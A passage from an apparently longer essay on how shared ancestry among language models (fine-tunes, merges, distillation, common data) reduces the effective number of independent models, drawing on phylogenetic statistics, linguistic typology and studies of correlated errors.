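Now take sixteen models, four from each of four bases, with a correlation of 0.8 within a family and 0.3 between families. Each model has three relatives in its own family and twelve models outside it, so

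n_eff = 16 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.3) = 16 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3

If all sixteen models had the politeness direction and we treated them as independent, the evidence would favour "close to inevitable" over "as likely as not", the two views compared earlier, by about 29,000 to 1. With 2.3 effective observations, the ratio is about 4 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is for averages, not yes-or-no traits. A thousand fine-tunes of each base would raise the effective number only to 2.35, while sixteen models from sixteen separate bases would raise it to 2.9.

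The answer depends heavily on the correlations, especially the one between families, since most pairs of models come from different families:

| Correlation within families | Correlation between families | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4.7 |

A researcher can't estimate these correlations from a single trait, so they have to measure many traits in every model and split the variance into parts. In the example, 0.3 of the variance is common to all the models, 0.5 is specific to a family and 0.2 is specific to a single model. Two models from the same family share the first two parts, so their correlation is 0.8, while models from different families share only the first, so theirs is 0.3.

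The choice of traits matters because the similarity common to all the models may come from convergence. If models from every family represent something alike because that representation works well for language, a researcher who treats all their similarity as dependence will dismiss good evidence. Safer estimates of the correlations come from traits that have no reason to recur, such as arbitrary mistakes, or from training runs with known amounts of shared data. These estimates may not apply to other traits, since fine-tuning changes a model's tone more easily than its knowledge, so it makes sense to report a range of effective numbers.

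### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. In the example this leaves 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 2.1 effective models, so discarding twelve of the sixteen reduces the effective number very little. Discarding models can even increase it when families differ in size. If thirteen of the models came from one base and one from each of the other three, a plain average over all sixteen would be equivalent to only 1.5 effective models. The researcher should choose the representatives at random or before seeing the results.

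Sampling only one model per family leaves no way to study differences within families, such as whether a feature is stronger in larger models. Felsenstein suggested that biologists who don't know the full tree could fall back on comparing pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats. To study differences within families, a researcher could likewise take a small and a large model from each series and count how often the feature is stronger in the large one.

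The second remedy keeps all the models and adds a random effect for family:

score = overall average + family's offset + model's own offset

The statistical model treats the families' offsets as draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary, so a large family can't dominate. But with only four families, that estimate will be poor. A family effect also doesn't capture anything that shifts every family together, such as a web crawl that all the developers used. In the sixteen-model example, the statistical model would capture only the 0.5 and 0.2 parts of the variance, and the average would seem as precise as one from about five independent models.

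The third remedy assigns each pair of models a correlation based on how the pedigree connects them, and uses those correlations to weight the models. Statisticians call this generalized least squares. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, showed that it is functionally identical to independent contrasts. With thirteen models from one base and three others, the method gives 2.2 effective models instead of 1.5.

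It also requires the most information. Every branch needs a length that reflects how far training moved the trait, and the number of training tokens is a poor guide because a short fine-tune can change a behaviour completely. Separately pretrained base models have no common ancestor in a pedigree of weights, so the correlations between them have to be estimated from other information, such as roughly how much training data they share.

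### How linguists handle families

Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit words and grammar. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tested two proposed patterns with all three approaches: treating languages as independent, adding a family effect, and combining family effects with a tree of the world's languages. The first pattern is that languages with more prefixes tend to have prepositions, while languages with more suffixes tend to have postpositions, which follow the noun. The second is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds.

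| Analysis | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent languages | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Family effect: between families | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Family effect: within families | 0.50, very uncertain | −0.07 |
| Tree: between families | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Tree: changes along branches | 0.35 | −0.04 |

The first pattern survives, since languages have repeatedly tended to become more prepositional as they became more prefixing. The second appears only between families. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania and the Americas, so Jäger attributes the correlation to geography and historical accident. He says the lack of change along the branches essentially rules out a direct causal link. This claim is a little strong, because populations can grow or collapse within a few generations, while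 sounds may respond more slowly.

The family effect alone could not show whether the first pattern holds within families. It treats Spanish as being as close to Greek as to Portuguese, and assumes that languages in an old family are as alike as those in a young one. The tree avoids both problems and fitted both datasets much better, but it also has errors. Only 59 of the 84 established families with at least four languages in the tree form single branches.

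In models, the first pattern would be a link between two features that reappears when developers train new base models and again when they fine-tune them. A correlation that appears only when comparing models from different developers would be more like the second pattern.

### When the pedigree is a network

A tree allows each model only one parent, but a merged model has several. In Cebrian (2026), *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, merges account for 11,594 of the 45,106 recorded links from text-generating parents to their descendants, or about a quarter. Distillation also adds parents, so a model such as Vicuna 1.5 is grouped with Llama 2 for some traits and with ChatGPT for others.

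Independent contrasts require a tree, since each step replaces two relatives with a single ancestor. A covariance matrix can handle several parents. Suppose models A and B have a correlation of 0.3, and a merge of the two has a trait equal to the average of theirs plus some noise, with the same variance as before. Its correlation with each parent is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

A and B alone count as 2 ÷ 1.3 = 1.54 effective models. Including the merge in a plain average lowers this to 1.45. The merge adds only noise to the information from its parents, so the best weighting would set its weight to zero.

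Real traits may not combine so neatly. A merged model can keep one parent's behaviour in full and lose the other's, so the strength of each link must depend on the trait. The network must also include every parent, with the kind and date of each link, and count teachers and major datasets as ancestors. Few public records contain all this. Jäger's models of languages have a similar gap because they leave out borrowing between neighbours.

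### Do families share errors?

The best evidence on real language models comes from their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% for 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% for 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, compared with 33%.

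On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy and other differences, agreement between two models was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same architecture. Many of the 349 models are fine-tunes, so models with the same architecture often share a trained base, and the 7.6-point difference probably partly reflects inherited weights.

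More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. Sharing a company added only 2.2 points. However, the study's margins of error are too narrow because of Galton's problem. Its regression treats 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models as separate observations, although each model appears in 348 of them.

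Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Scholars who found such similar errors in two manuscripts would suspect a common source, and there is the same reason to doubt that these models are independent.

The same study simulated the effect of such overlap on hiring. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, about 0.3%, would get no interview. With the models, about 20% got none, roughly what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so the models' errors may not explain all of the rejections.

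Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, after asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise, and the formula for effective sample size would give 1.2 models.

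But the measure inflates the correlation, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all the models. Suppose two forecasters pick unrelated numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions resolve as yes. Their errors share the outcome's variance of 0.25, and each forecaster's errors have a total variance of 0.25 + 0.04, so the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86. These two forecasters would therefore score higher than any of Spiro's pairs. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no would remove this effect.

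### Founder effects in open models

In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population, whose members then carry whatever traits those few happened to have. Cebrian looked for this effect among vision-language models, which take both images and text, using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Of 1,063 recorded fine-tuning links that led to a vision-language model, 94.5% started from another. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tuning links from text-generating models led to a vision-language model. Most models that can read images therefore inherited the ability, so the number of such models is a poor measure of how often developers created it.

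To measure how concentrated the parents are, Cebrian uses the effective number of founders:

N_eff = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Here each s is one parent's share of the fine-tuned descendants. The most used parent, a document-reading model called Donut, has 28.2%, and the top three together have 48.9%. Cebrian describes these as shares of all fine-tuned descendants, but the fifteen shares he lists add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out less popular parents. The fifteen listed parents are equivalent to about 7.8 equally used founders.

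Even that overstates their independence, because several are versions of one another. The list contains four Qwen vision models and four copies or sizes of Gemma 3. Grouping each series, including the two PaliGemma models, reduces the effective number to about 4.9. The true number of origins could be lower still, because about 60% of vision-language releases have no recorded parent, and some of these may have an unrecorded one. For example, the second most used founder is a LLaVA model whose name shows it was built on Mistral-7B.

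### Convergence or common data?

The agreement between accurate models from different developers is the most interesting result for claims of convergence, but it has at least three possible causes. The models may have independently developed the same flawed way of answering. They may have learned the same mistakes from the same pages. Or, on the questions that accurate models still miss, one particular wrong answer may be especially easy to choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right, and that better models may choose them more often.

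Errors in the answer key would also make strong models' mistakes look more alike. Suppose 50 of 1,000 four-choice questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and every model gives the true answer to them. Two weak models both miss another 300 questions and choose the same wrong answer on a third of those, so they agree on 150 of 350 apparent errors, or 43%. Two strong models both miss only another 50 and also agree on a third of those, so they agree on about 67 of 100 apparent errors, or 67%, even though their real mistakes are no more alike than the weak models' are.

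Spiro's comparison with human forecasters slightly supports the idea that models share biases because they share training data. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, people's forecasts were most biased on much the same subjects as the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87). People can't have learned those biases from chatbots, so the models may have picked them up from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and for questions resolved after the release the correlation was −0.28.

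A better test would first remove questions with faulty keys and compare models of equal accuracy. Researchers could then write questions about invented people and places, each answerable from a short accompanying passage. If models from different developers still chose the same wrong answers more often than the questions' difficulty would predict, the models could not have copied those answers from a common page. They might still share habits learned from similar text, so researchers could next train models to the same accuracy on separate bodies of text, with no common teacher. If the shared errors fell to the level expected by chance, common data would be the likely cause. If the errors stayed just as common, each training run would count as a separate origin of the mistake, at least with respect to the data.
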